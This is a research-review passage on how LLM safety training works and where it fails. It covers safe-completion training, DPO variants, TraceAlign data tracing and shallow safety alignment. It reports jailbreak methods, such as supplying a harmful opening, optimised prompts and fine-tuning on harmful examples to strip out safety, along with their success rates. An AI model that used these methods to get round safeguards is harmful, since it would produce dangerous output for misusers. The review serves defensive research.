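In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on other prompts stayed about the same. Helpfulness, scored on a four-point scale, rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. These two production models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the controlled results are better evidence for the training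 method.

Yuan and colleagues also randomly sampled 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from the same pool. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' responses.

| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |

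The controlled comparison shows a small gain in safety and a large gain in helpfulness. The gain in helpfulness is the best evidence that training can teach a model to help safely, because a filter applied to the refusal-trained model could not have produced those better answers.

The models' failures were usually less serious after safe-completion training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grading model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, refusal training did slightly better on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the safe-completion model's additional failures were probably minor. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so it is weak evidence of how either kind of training withstands a determined attacker.

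OpenAI treats the method as one layer of protection, and its post on safe-completions shows training alongside input analysis and content filtering. Dai and colleagues likewise recommended adding checks before and after their trained model. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings because those account for most use. This is a useful test of safe-completion training, which teaches the model to reason about the policy before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

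### What the penalty acts on and who sets its strength

| Source | What the penalty acts on | What sets its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Average cost of responses | A multiplier that follows the developer's limit |
| Pandit and colleagues | Average cost above the limit | A fixed number chosen by the developer |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Average cost plus an allowance for uncertainty | A multiplier that follows the limit and the permitted chance of error |
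| Kim and colleagues | The unsafe response in a pair | Safety labels and a fixed margin |
| Yuan and colleagues | Each response, according to severity | A grading model that applies the written policy |

None of these methods identifies the token at which a response becomes unsafe. In Chittepu and colleagues' version of reinforcement learning, one score for the whole response multiplies the update to every token, so a harmless opening receives the same penalty as the harmful passage after it. This partly cancels out over many examples, because the same openings also appear in safe responses. SafeDPO's loss, like DPO's, depends on the sum over a whole response, so it has the same weakness that *TRACE* identified in DPO.

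The multiplier λ saves the developer from choosing a weight, but it can't correct errors in the cost model. If the cost model overestimates the harm of certain words, a rising λ will train the language model to avoid them. Under SafeDPO's strict rule, a mistaken safety label can reverse a preference pair and teach the model to prefer a less helpful answer over a harmless, more helpful one. Safe-completion training lets a grader score borderline cases between safe and unsafe.

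## The case for tracing unsafe text to its training data

Safety penalties don't identify which words made a response unsafe or where the model learned them. In *TRACEALIGN*, Das, Jain and Chadha (2025) try to find both. They argue that when a safety-trained model gives an unsafe answer, it is often repeating a fragment it memorised from its training data, and that fine-tuning is only a "veneer" over such memories. A developer who can find the fragment could use the match in a filter, a training penalty and a rule for choosing tokens.

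Each refusal would also come with the matching words, the document that contains them and a score, so a person could check the evidence. The developer could then remove the document before training the next model. Das and colleagues report that their three defences together cut unsafe responses to a set of adversarial prompts by up to 85%.

### Finding a passage in trillions of tokens

The approach builds on OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. The tool finds parts of a response that appear word for word in that data. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

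The search relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the suffix that starts there. A suffix is everything from one position to the end. The sentence "the cat sat on the mat" has six suffixes, and in alphabetical order they start with "cat sat", "mat", "on the", "sat on", "the cat" and "the mat". Sorting puts every occurrence of a phrase together, like the two uses of "the" here. The software can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

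For each position in a response, OLMoTrace searches a sorted list of text from the training corpus for everything from that position onward. The corpus almost never contains all of that text, but the entries on either side of where it would go in the list share the most opening words with it, so one search finds the longest match from that position. OLMoTrace then drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Tracing a typical response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

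*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, illustrates tracing with a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. The phrases that match training documents include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". The model may have copied these phrases, or it may have learned the facts elsewhere and worded them in a common way. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of the output.

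A response usually has too many matches to display, so OLMoTrace multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products. These matches tend to be long or contain unusual words. Das and colleagues use almost the same product to decide whether a response is dangerous.

### An index of unsafe text

Das and colleagues built a suffix array, TraceIndex, from 1.3 billion tokens of training text that they considered unsafe. They ignored any span (a run of consecutive tokens) that appeared more than three times in this index, because they expected frequent spans to be boilerplate and rare ones to be memorised. They report that this limit removed 62% of noisy matches.

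Most evidence, however, shows that models are more likely to copy text that is repeated often in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested sequences that appeared between 2 and 900 times. Models rarely reproduced sequences that appeared only a few times, and the rate of reproduction rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found the same pattern.

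*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives some support to Das and colleagues. It measures memorisation by how much a model's performance on a text depends on training on it. Among frequently repeated texts, this measure fell as the number of near-copies rose (r = −0.39). But a filter that looks for copied text depends on what models reproduce, so the evidence on copying is more relevant.

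The limit also counts copies only in the unsafe index. A span that appears once there could appear thousands of times in the rest of the training data. If the index contains four copies of a dangerous passage, every part of that passage appears at least four times, so the system ignores all of it. The limit can therefore exclude the unsafe passages that a model is most likely to repeat.

### What the Belief Conflict Index measures

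Each remaining match receives a score called the Belief Conflict Index (BCI). For a span s of m tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{BCI}(s)=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_{\text{train}}(t_j)$$

where P<sub>train</sub>(t) is the share of all tokens in the training corpus that are t. Das and colleagues treat a score above 20 as dangerous. They chose this threshold by comparing scores for safe text with scores for responses to adversarial prompts.

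The table shows the scores of some harmless text, with invented frequencies and each word counted as one token.

| Text | Token frequencies | BCI |
|---|---|---|
| "sourdough starter hydration schedule" | 0.00001, 0.00001, 0.000005, 0.0001 | 44.4 |
| "this is what it was" | 0.01 each | 23.0 |
| Seven of the most common tokens | 0.05 each | 21.0 |
| "lemon drizzle" | 0.0001 each | 18.4 |

A baking phrase scores more than twice the threshold of 20, and a span of five everyday words also exceeds it. If no token makes up more than 5% of the corpus, every span of seven or more tokens scores above the threshold. A single token would need a frequency below about two in a billion to exceed it, so a one-word slur would almost never trigger the filter by itself.

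These scores use natural logarithms. Das and colleagues don't specify the base, and the baking phrase would score only 19.3 with base-10 logarithms. Their worked example comes to about 64 with natural logarithms, but they report 57.5.

The score measures rarity and length. It doesn't depend on word order, and changing "always" to "never" barely affects it if the two words are about equally common. It is also a poor guide to memorisation, which Das and colleagues say it captures. For example, "soda" is a rare word in most text, but almost any model will write it after "bicarbonate of". Das and colleagues acknowledge that the score can penalise rare but harmless phrases and suggest that a future version could account for context.

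They also offer a version divided by the number of tokens, which removes the effect of length. It would need a much lower threshold, since the baking phrase averages only 11 per token. An appendix gives another version, which compares the model's "beliefs" with those of safety-trained text. This would be closer to measuring a conflict, but they don't explain how to calculate either set of beliefs, and their three defences use the frequency formula.

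In practice, then, detection depends mostly on the match with the unsafe index. Even such a match is weak evidence of danger if the index contains whole documents, because a dangerous document also includes ordinary sentences. When Das and colleagues reviewed their false alarms, they found words with two meanings, such as "fuse", and matches with no real source in the training data.

### TraceShield and Prov-Decode

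TraceShield, the filter, finds the spans in a finished response that match the unsafe index, calculates the BCI of each, and rejects the response if any score is above 20.

Suppose the library chatbot has an index of passages that give away the endings of novels, and one passage contains the line "the gardener buried the letter beneath the sundial". With plausible word frequencies, this line scores about 65, so TraceShield would refuse a response that repeated it. It would not detect the paraphrase "the letter was under the sundial, where the gardener had hidden it" unless part of that wording also matched the index.

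Prov-Decode applies the same check during beam search. Before adding a token w to a partial response y<sub>&lt;t</sub>, it looks for a match ending at that token and subtracts a penalty γ if the match scores above 20:

$$\text{score}(w)=\log\pi(w\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\gamma\,\mathbf 1\{\mathrm{BCI}(s_w)>20\}$$

Here s<sub>w</sub> is the matched span. Suppose the chatbot has written "The gardener", and the model gives "buried" a probability of 0.7 as the next token and "watered" 0.2. Adding "buried" completes a matching span that scores about 25. "Buried" still ranks first if γ is below 1.25, but "watered" overtakes it if γ is higher. An infinite γ rules out every flagged token.

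Unlike TraceShield, the veto still lets the user get an answer. But it acts on the first few words of a match, before the response shows whether it is unsafe, so it would also rule out "The gardener buried the tulip bulbs".

If every candidate in the beam is above the threshold, Prov-Decode samples the next token at a temperature of 1.5, which raises the chance of picking less likely tokens. With two options at 90% and 10%, the probabilities become 81% and 19%. Prov-Decode can still select a flagged token, because the sampling formula doesn't exclude them. If every candidate is above the threshold for three steps in a row, the model refuses and cites the matching span. A developer would need to hide that citation from users, since it could contain the dangerous text.

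### A training penalty with no gradient

The third defence, the Contrastive Belief Deconfliction (CBD) loss, is meant for the same problem as SafeDPO: DPO favours the preferred response in a pair even if it is unsafe. Das and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the matched span s<sub>w</sub> in the preferred response scores above the threshold:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{BCI}(s_w)-20\big)$$

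As written, this penalty cannot change the model. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The preferred response is fixed text in the dataset, and the token frequencies are fixed counts from the corpus. Neither depends on the model's weights θ, so

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\cdot 0$$

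Suppose the preferred response contains the sundial line, whose score exceeds the threshold by about 45. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds about 4.5 to the loss. The model still receives the same update as under DPO alone, and that update favours the response with the spoiler. Das and colleagues state that above the threshold, the penalty's gradient equals the BCI's, but the BCI's gradient is always zero. They list a differentiable version as future work.

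They still report far fewer unsafe responses after training with the CBD loss. Their code may have used a different formula from the printed one, or the improvement may have come from the training pairs. In their printed examples, the preferred response is safe and the rejected response contains the unsafe span. Ordinary DPO would already train the model to favour the safe response in such a pair, and the printed penalty would usually be zero. Their printed version of DPO also omits the reference model.

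The code and training data could resolve the question. The abstract links to an implementation, but Das and colleagues also promise to release the code, preference pairs and matches on publication. They posted the paper in August 2025. There appears to be no later version, and no other group seems to have published a reply or replication.

### Repairing the penalty

One repair is to move the score inside the DPO loss, where a fixed number can affect the gradient. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) does this with a margin that reflects how much better one response is than the other. If s<sub>l</sub> is the flagged span in the rejected response, a developer could use

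$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)-\alpha\,\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{BCI}(s_l)-20\big)\Big)$$

In the earlier Python example, the weight on the next update was 0.38. If the rejected response scored 45 above the threshold, an α of 0.04 would raise the weight to 0.79, so the model would learn more from pairs with a high-scoring match.

This margin doesn't help when the preferred response is the unsafe one. A developer could then adapt the method in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024), which, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, relabels each pair according to reward minus λ times cost. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 3 and exceeds the BCI threshold by 45, while the other has a reward of 2 and no match. With that excess as the cost and λ = 0.05, their scores are 0.75 and 2, so the labels swap.

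Another repair is to penalise the probability that the model gives to the flagged words:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\sum_{t\in s}\log\big(1-\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

A flagged token with probability 0.9 adds 2.3λ to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds 0.1λ. This term has a gradient and, unlike most safety penalties, acts on particular words.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, tested whether two penalties of this kind, which directly lower the probability of chosen passages, would stop Llama 3.1 8B from copying books. The copying rate on book excerpts fell from 15.6% to 0.4% with one method and to zero with the other. In creative writing, the rate stayed close to its original 17.3% with both. Penalising known passages can therefore nearly eliminate copying of those passages without making the model less likely to copy others.

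Chen and colleagues' own method, ParaPO, generalised better. It uses DPO with a memorised passage as the rejected text and a paraphrase as the preferred text, and it cut copying to 1.6% on books and 12.9% in creative writing. They tested directly for memorisation by giving the model the first 64 tokens of a web document and measuring how closely it reproduced the next 32. When they trained on random passages instead of memorised ones, copying on books fell only to 12.6%. A direct test like this would be a better basis for TraceAlign than rarity. But ParaPO also cut the model's success at reciting requested quotations from 26.5% to 1.5%. A safety version would also need safe answers as the preferred text, because a paraphrase of a dangerous passage is still dangerous.

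A developer could also apply the penalty to responses that the model writes during training. Let e(y) be the amount by which the highest-scoring match in response y exceeds the threshold, or zero if none does. The average and its gradient are

$$J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)],\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[e(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

If the chatbot repeats the sundial line in 10% of its responses and nothing else matches, J is 4.5, and training can lower it by making that line less likely. This is the same approach as Safe RLHF, with e(y) in place of the learned cost. It also requires reinforcement learning, which DPO avoids and which Liu, Zheng and Sun say takes a lot of computation and is often unstable.

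All these repairs would still penalize long or unusual passages most, regardless of how dangerous they are. A simple label for unsafe matches might work just as well. The model could also avoid the average penalty by rewording the same information.

### Copies, paraphrases and missing training data

Das and colleagues accept that exact matching can miss paraphrases. They describe approximate matching in an appendix but list it elsewhere as future work, so it isn't clear whether they tested exact or approximate matching.

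Earlier research suggests that blocking exact copies of training data leads models to produce close copies instead. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built MemFree, a forerunner of Prov-Decode. It blocks any token that would complete a sequence of a set length found in the training data. The models then often produced nearly identical text by changing the punctuation or spelling or using a synonym, even when nobody was trying to defeat the filter.

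Small changes to a text also make its source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in code snippets and searching for the originals. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival on a measure of how near the top of the results the true source appears. Each renamed variable broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared.

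The approach therefore depends on how much unsafe text is copied exactly from training data. Das and colleagues can't estimate this from their benchmark, because they kept only prompts whose unsafe responses matched known sources. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) also describes harmful associations as coming from training data and surviving safety training, but a model can learn an association without memorising a passage.

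Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, provide evidence against a purely memory-based account of harmful answers. They set to zero a few weights that supported one kind of harmful answer, such as malware, and this also greatly reduced other kinds, including hate speech. If unsafe answers were separate memorised passages, removing one kind should have had little effect on the others. But the altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, so the knowledge in harmful answers could come from memorised text.

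*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to examine OLMo-2-32B's answers to moral questions and found little word-for-word overlap with the training data. Only about 1% of the copied tokens were in the final decision. Copying could be more common in dangerous instructions than in moral judgements, because such instructions may require exact quantities and names.

Tracing also requires the training data, which most developers of leading models keep private. Das and colleagues suggest using a substitute corpus. One of the models they tested was Llama 2, whose training data Meta has not released. A match in a substitute corpus can show that a response resembles a known unsafe document, but not that the model learned from that document. With a substitute corpus, TraceShield works much like any other filter that compares text with a blocklist.

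### Tracing behaviour to preference pairs

Stronger evidence for tracing comes from a method that doesn't look for copied words. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO. The earlier version refused certain harmful requests that the later version answered, so the cause must have been in the DPO stage. Das and colleagues say their method cannot identify which training stage is responsible.

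The researchers collected 150 requests on which the two versions differed. They ran both responses to each request through the earlier version and subtracted the average activations of the refusal from those of the harmful answer. Averaging these differences gave a direction b for the change in behaviour. They then calculated the same kind of difference for each DPO training pair and measured how closely the two directions agreed:

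$$\text{score}=\cos\big(b,\;h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big)$$

Here h(y) is the average activation over a response. A score near 1 means the pair teaches the new behaviour, and a score near −1 means it teaches the opposite. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused it.

The researchers then tested whether these pairs had caused the behaviour. They removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs from a set of 378,000 and repeated the DPO training. The rate of harmful responses to 120 new prompts fell by 63%, with no loss in general performance. Swapping the labels on the same pairs instead cut the rate by 78%, with a small drop in mathematics performance. SafeDPO would make the same swaps if the pairs had correct safety labels. The responses in the training data came from 20 models, and removing all the data from the four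 worst cut the rate by 84%.

Das and colleagues did not run a comparable test, which would have required removing the matching documents and retraining a model. They acknowledge that nobody has verified a causal link between the spans and the responses. The test would take far more computation for them, because they would have to repeat the initial training on trillions of tokens. Goodfire's method has a narrower use. It explains why a model began to comply with harmful requests, but not where it learned the information in its answers, and the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for.

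## Does preference training remove unsafe behaviour or only make it less likely?

A filter is a useful extra if preference training removes a model's capacity for unsafe text, but developers need filters or steering if training only makes such text less likely, because attackers look for the cases that remain. The reweighting formula for RLHF never reduces a probability to zero, which supports the second view. But the formula describes an ideal model, and a probability of one in a trillion would be effectively zero for most purposes, so experiments on real models are a better guide.

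### When the preferred response loses probability too

DPO tends to make both responses in a pair less likely, and the preferred one can lose most of its probability. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −10, and training moves the preferred one to −12 and the rejected one to −20. The gap grows from 0 to 8, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371, but the preferred response is only 14% (e⁻²) as likely as it was before training.

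Other responses must gain whatever probability these two lose. The amount here is less than 0.01% of the total, but a model that becomes less likely to write one refusal often becomes less likely to write similar refusals too. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the preferred response's probability. It does no harm if the probability goes to equally good responses, but they call it catastrophic if much worse ones gain, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

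In the simplest experiment, researchers trained the small open model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single prompt. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

The explanation lies in how the model represents words. It stores a vector W<sub>z</sub> for each token z and multiplies it by the current activations to get the token's score. For a pair of one-token answers, a small DPO update changes the log-probability of any other token z as follows, where the constant is the same for all of them:

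$$\text{change in }\log\pi(z)\;\propto\;\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle+\text{constant}$$

Suppose the vectors are (−2, 1) for "No" and (−3, 1) for "Never", with the first number standing for agreement. Subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels most of the negative meaning they share and leaves (1, 0), which points towards agreement. Along this direction, "Yes", at (2, 1), scores +2 and "Nope", at (−2, 1), scores −2.

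For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score called CHES. If H(y) is the sum of the model's final activations over a response, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H(y_w),H(y_l)\rangle-\lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. In tests on two general preference datasets, pairs with higher scores produced more displacement.

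The researchers then used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge preferred refusals to other responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a general reward model chose between them. Training instead cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts. Refusal was the only goal of this training, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result.

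Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response. Keeping up to 15% worked as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. The filter mostly discarded pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was. Training on a separate dataset with clearly different responses also avoided the problem, so the fall came from combining DPO with near-identical pairs. SafeDPO discards pairs of unsafe responses but keeps pairs of safe ones, so it could in principle have the same problem, although its published results show no such fall.

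Researchers still treat displacement as an open problem. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) explains that under many losses like DPO's, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes dropping the fixed loss when a pair is ambiguous and instead checking whether a small change to the model improves its behaviour on that pair.

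### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response safety training has its effect. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the original versions. At each position k in the answer, they calculated the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions:

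$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

The chat model diverged greatly from the original model over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the original would.

Suppose training cuts the chance that the library chatbot opens a reply with "The murderer is" from 50% to 0.1%, but leaves a 90% chance that it names the murderer after that opening. The overall chance of a spoiler by this route falls from 45% to 0.09%. The chatbot would look almost perfectly safe in an ordinary test, but anything that made it open with those words would still produce the spoiler 90% of the time.

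Qi and colleagues found that the opening words of a response affect whether the rest is harmful. When they made Llama and Gemma models without safety training begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 69% to 2% for Llama and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to begin a response. When the researchers instead supplied the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

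The training data partly explains this. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, and a model that learns from its own responses rarely sees a harmful opening once it has learned to refuse. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a further, mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, training pushes up the score of each token by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the opening word has a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If a later word already has a probability of 0.95 because it follows naturally from the opening, the push is only 0.05. Their proof assumes that later tokens are nearly certain. In real text their probabilities are closer to 0.5, so the push on them is weaker but doesn't disappear.

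Qi and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 recovery examples, in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included harmless examples to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. The table shows attack success rates.

| Test | Original chat model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
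| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prompts optimised by computer | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The improvement also carried over to attacks that the examples did not imitate, though less completely.

The other remedy protects a model during later fine-tuning. It multiplies the usual update for each token by

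$$w_t=2\,\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log\pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t)-\log\pi(y_t)]\big)$$

where π<sub>chat</sub> is the model before fine-tuning and both probabilities depend on the preceding text. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. If its log-probability has risen by 2, the weight is 0.04 with β<sub>t</sub> = 2 and 0.90 with β<sub>t</sub> = 0.1. Qi and colleagues used high values for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint sometimes slowed useful learning: fine-tuning on school mathematics brought the model to 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%.

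### What DPO changes in the weights

Researchers can also check for removal by examining the model's weights. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less likely to write insults and obscenities. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Before applying DPO, they had found vectors in the weights that make toxic words more likely when activated. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, but many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the activations so that they triggered the vectors less often.

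The model could still produce toxic text after preference training, since adjusting just seven of its many thousands of units brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. This is stronger evidence that the ability survived than the small size of the weight changes, because small changes can add up to a large effect.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account of how DPO suppresses toxicity. In four models, they set the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network, some reducing toxic signals and others strengthening opposing ones. They too found the weights nearly the same before and after training. Both studies concern offensive language, which may work differently from the knowledge in dangerous instructions.

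### Training that reaches further

These findings come mostly from older models and ordinary training methods. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) show in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that changing the method can deepen DPO's effect. They first cleaned two public datasets, keeping only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. In one dataset, 82% of the "preferred" responses had been unsafe. They then sorted the pairs from easy to hard, based on whether the untrained model's own answer was closer to the safe or the unsafe response, and trained in three stages.

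At the start of each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model, which restores DPO's updates to full strength. The table compares this method with ordinary DPO on the same cleaned data. All three models started without their built-in safety training.

| Model | Harmful responses, ordinary DPO | Harmful responses, staged DPO | With a harmful opening, ordinary DPO | With a harmful opening, staged DPO |
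|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 14% | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 13% | 60% | 24% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10% | 3% | 34% | 15% |

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 for ordinary DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. A reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even ordinary DPO affected more than the opening words in this experiment. But these responses resembled the rejected ones in training, and the models still failed often when a harmful answer had begun.

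Recovery training has a similar limit. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models with much longer harmful openings. After 500 tokens, a Gemma 2 model with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the ordinary version almost never refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The test counted only stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it would have missed a model that stopped producing harmful text without using one.

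After safety training, the models' activations apparently still distinguished harmful text from harmless text, even when the models went on writing it. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and trained a linear probe on the activations there. The probe separated harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy on most of the models tested. An added check could use this signal. Stopping the response whenever the probe detected harm gave refusal rates near 100%, even after 2,500 tokens.

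Two recent methods aim to spread the effect of training through the model's reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a high KL divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts and a low one on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before deciding how to answer, and the divergence between versions with and without safety training peaks near the decision. A high divergence shows that training changed the text, but not that it made the text safer. For example, even ShallowDefend's version without safety training diverges from the base model throughout, because it also writes an assessment first.

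### Does reasoning make safety deeper?

A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before answering, which should give it a chance to notice a problem. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, and the three safest were reasoning models. Two were versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss and the third was Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. But when an attacker supplied the start of a model's reasoning or answer, the attack success rate rose 3.4-fold on average, and for one model, Seed-OSS-36B, it rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. Models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 were less safe than the models they started from, so later training can also reduce safety.

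Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, question whether the reasoning contributes much to safety. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of reasoning in four open models, including gpt-oss-20B. The probe predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, whether the model would eventually refuse. The researchers then cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight answers from each point. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After a fifth of the reasoning, disagreement averaged below 0.2, which is roughly what a 95% to 5% split would give.

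An early decision can be a good one, since many requests are obviously harmless or harmful. A more serious problem is that in each of the four models, turning reasoning on reduced either harmful answers or false refusals but increased the other. Training methods meant to encourage deliberation mostly increased refusals.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied smaller models that had learned from larger ones to reason about safety policies. For many prompts that had produced an unsafe response, more than half of eight new responses were safe. Unsafe responses also had activations closer than those of safe responses to the activations of the base model (the model before safety training), even after further reinforcement learning. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour is left over from the base model. The similarity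 supports this but doesn't establish it, because safety training taught the models to refuse, so refusals would look less like the base model in any case.

The evidence therefore suggests that preference training suppresses unsafe behaviour rather than removing it, at least for the methods and models that researchers can inspect. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions against the stronger claim that trained safety is merely a filter attached to an unchanged model. Newer commercial models resist misuse better, but not in every respect. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 overall, but slightly less robust when someone else supplies the start of its response.

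### Models that anyone can download

Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone running the model can leave out the filters, so only its safety training remains to prevent unsafe output. Further fine-tuning can weaken the effect of that training. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model what its answers contained across 11 categories of harm, so it must already have had most of that knowledge.

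Researchers have developed techniques to make trained safety harder to undo, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. Some methods try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that these methods have tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that as few as ten unrelated training examples have brought it back.

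Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to later learning hazardous capabilities than methods applied after initial training did. Of these approaches, this comes closest to real removal, because the model never learns much of the material. Tracing could help find such material, but the developer has to know what to exclude before an expensive training run begins.

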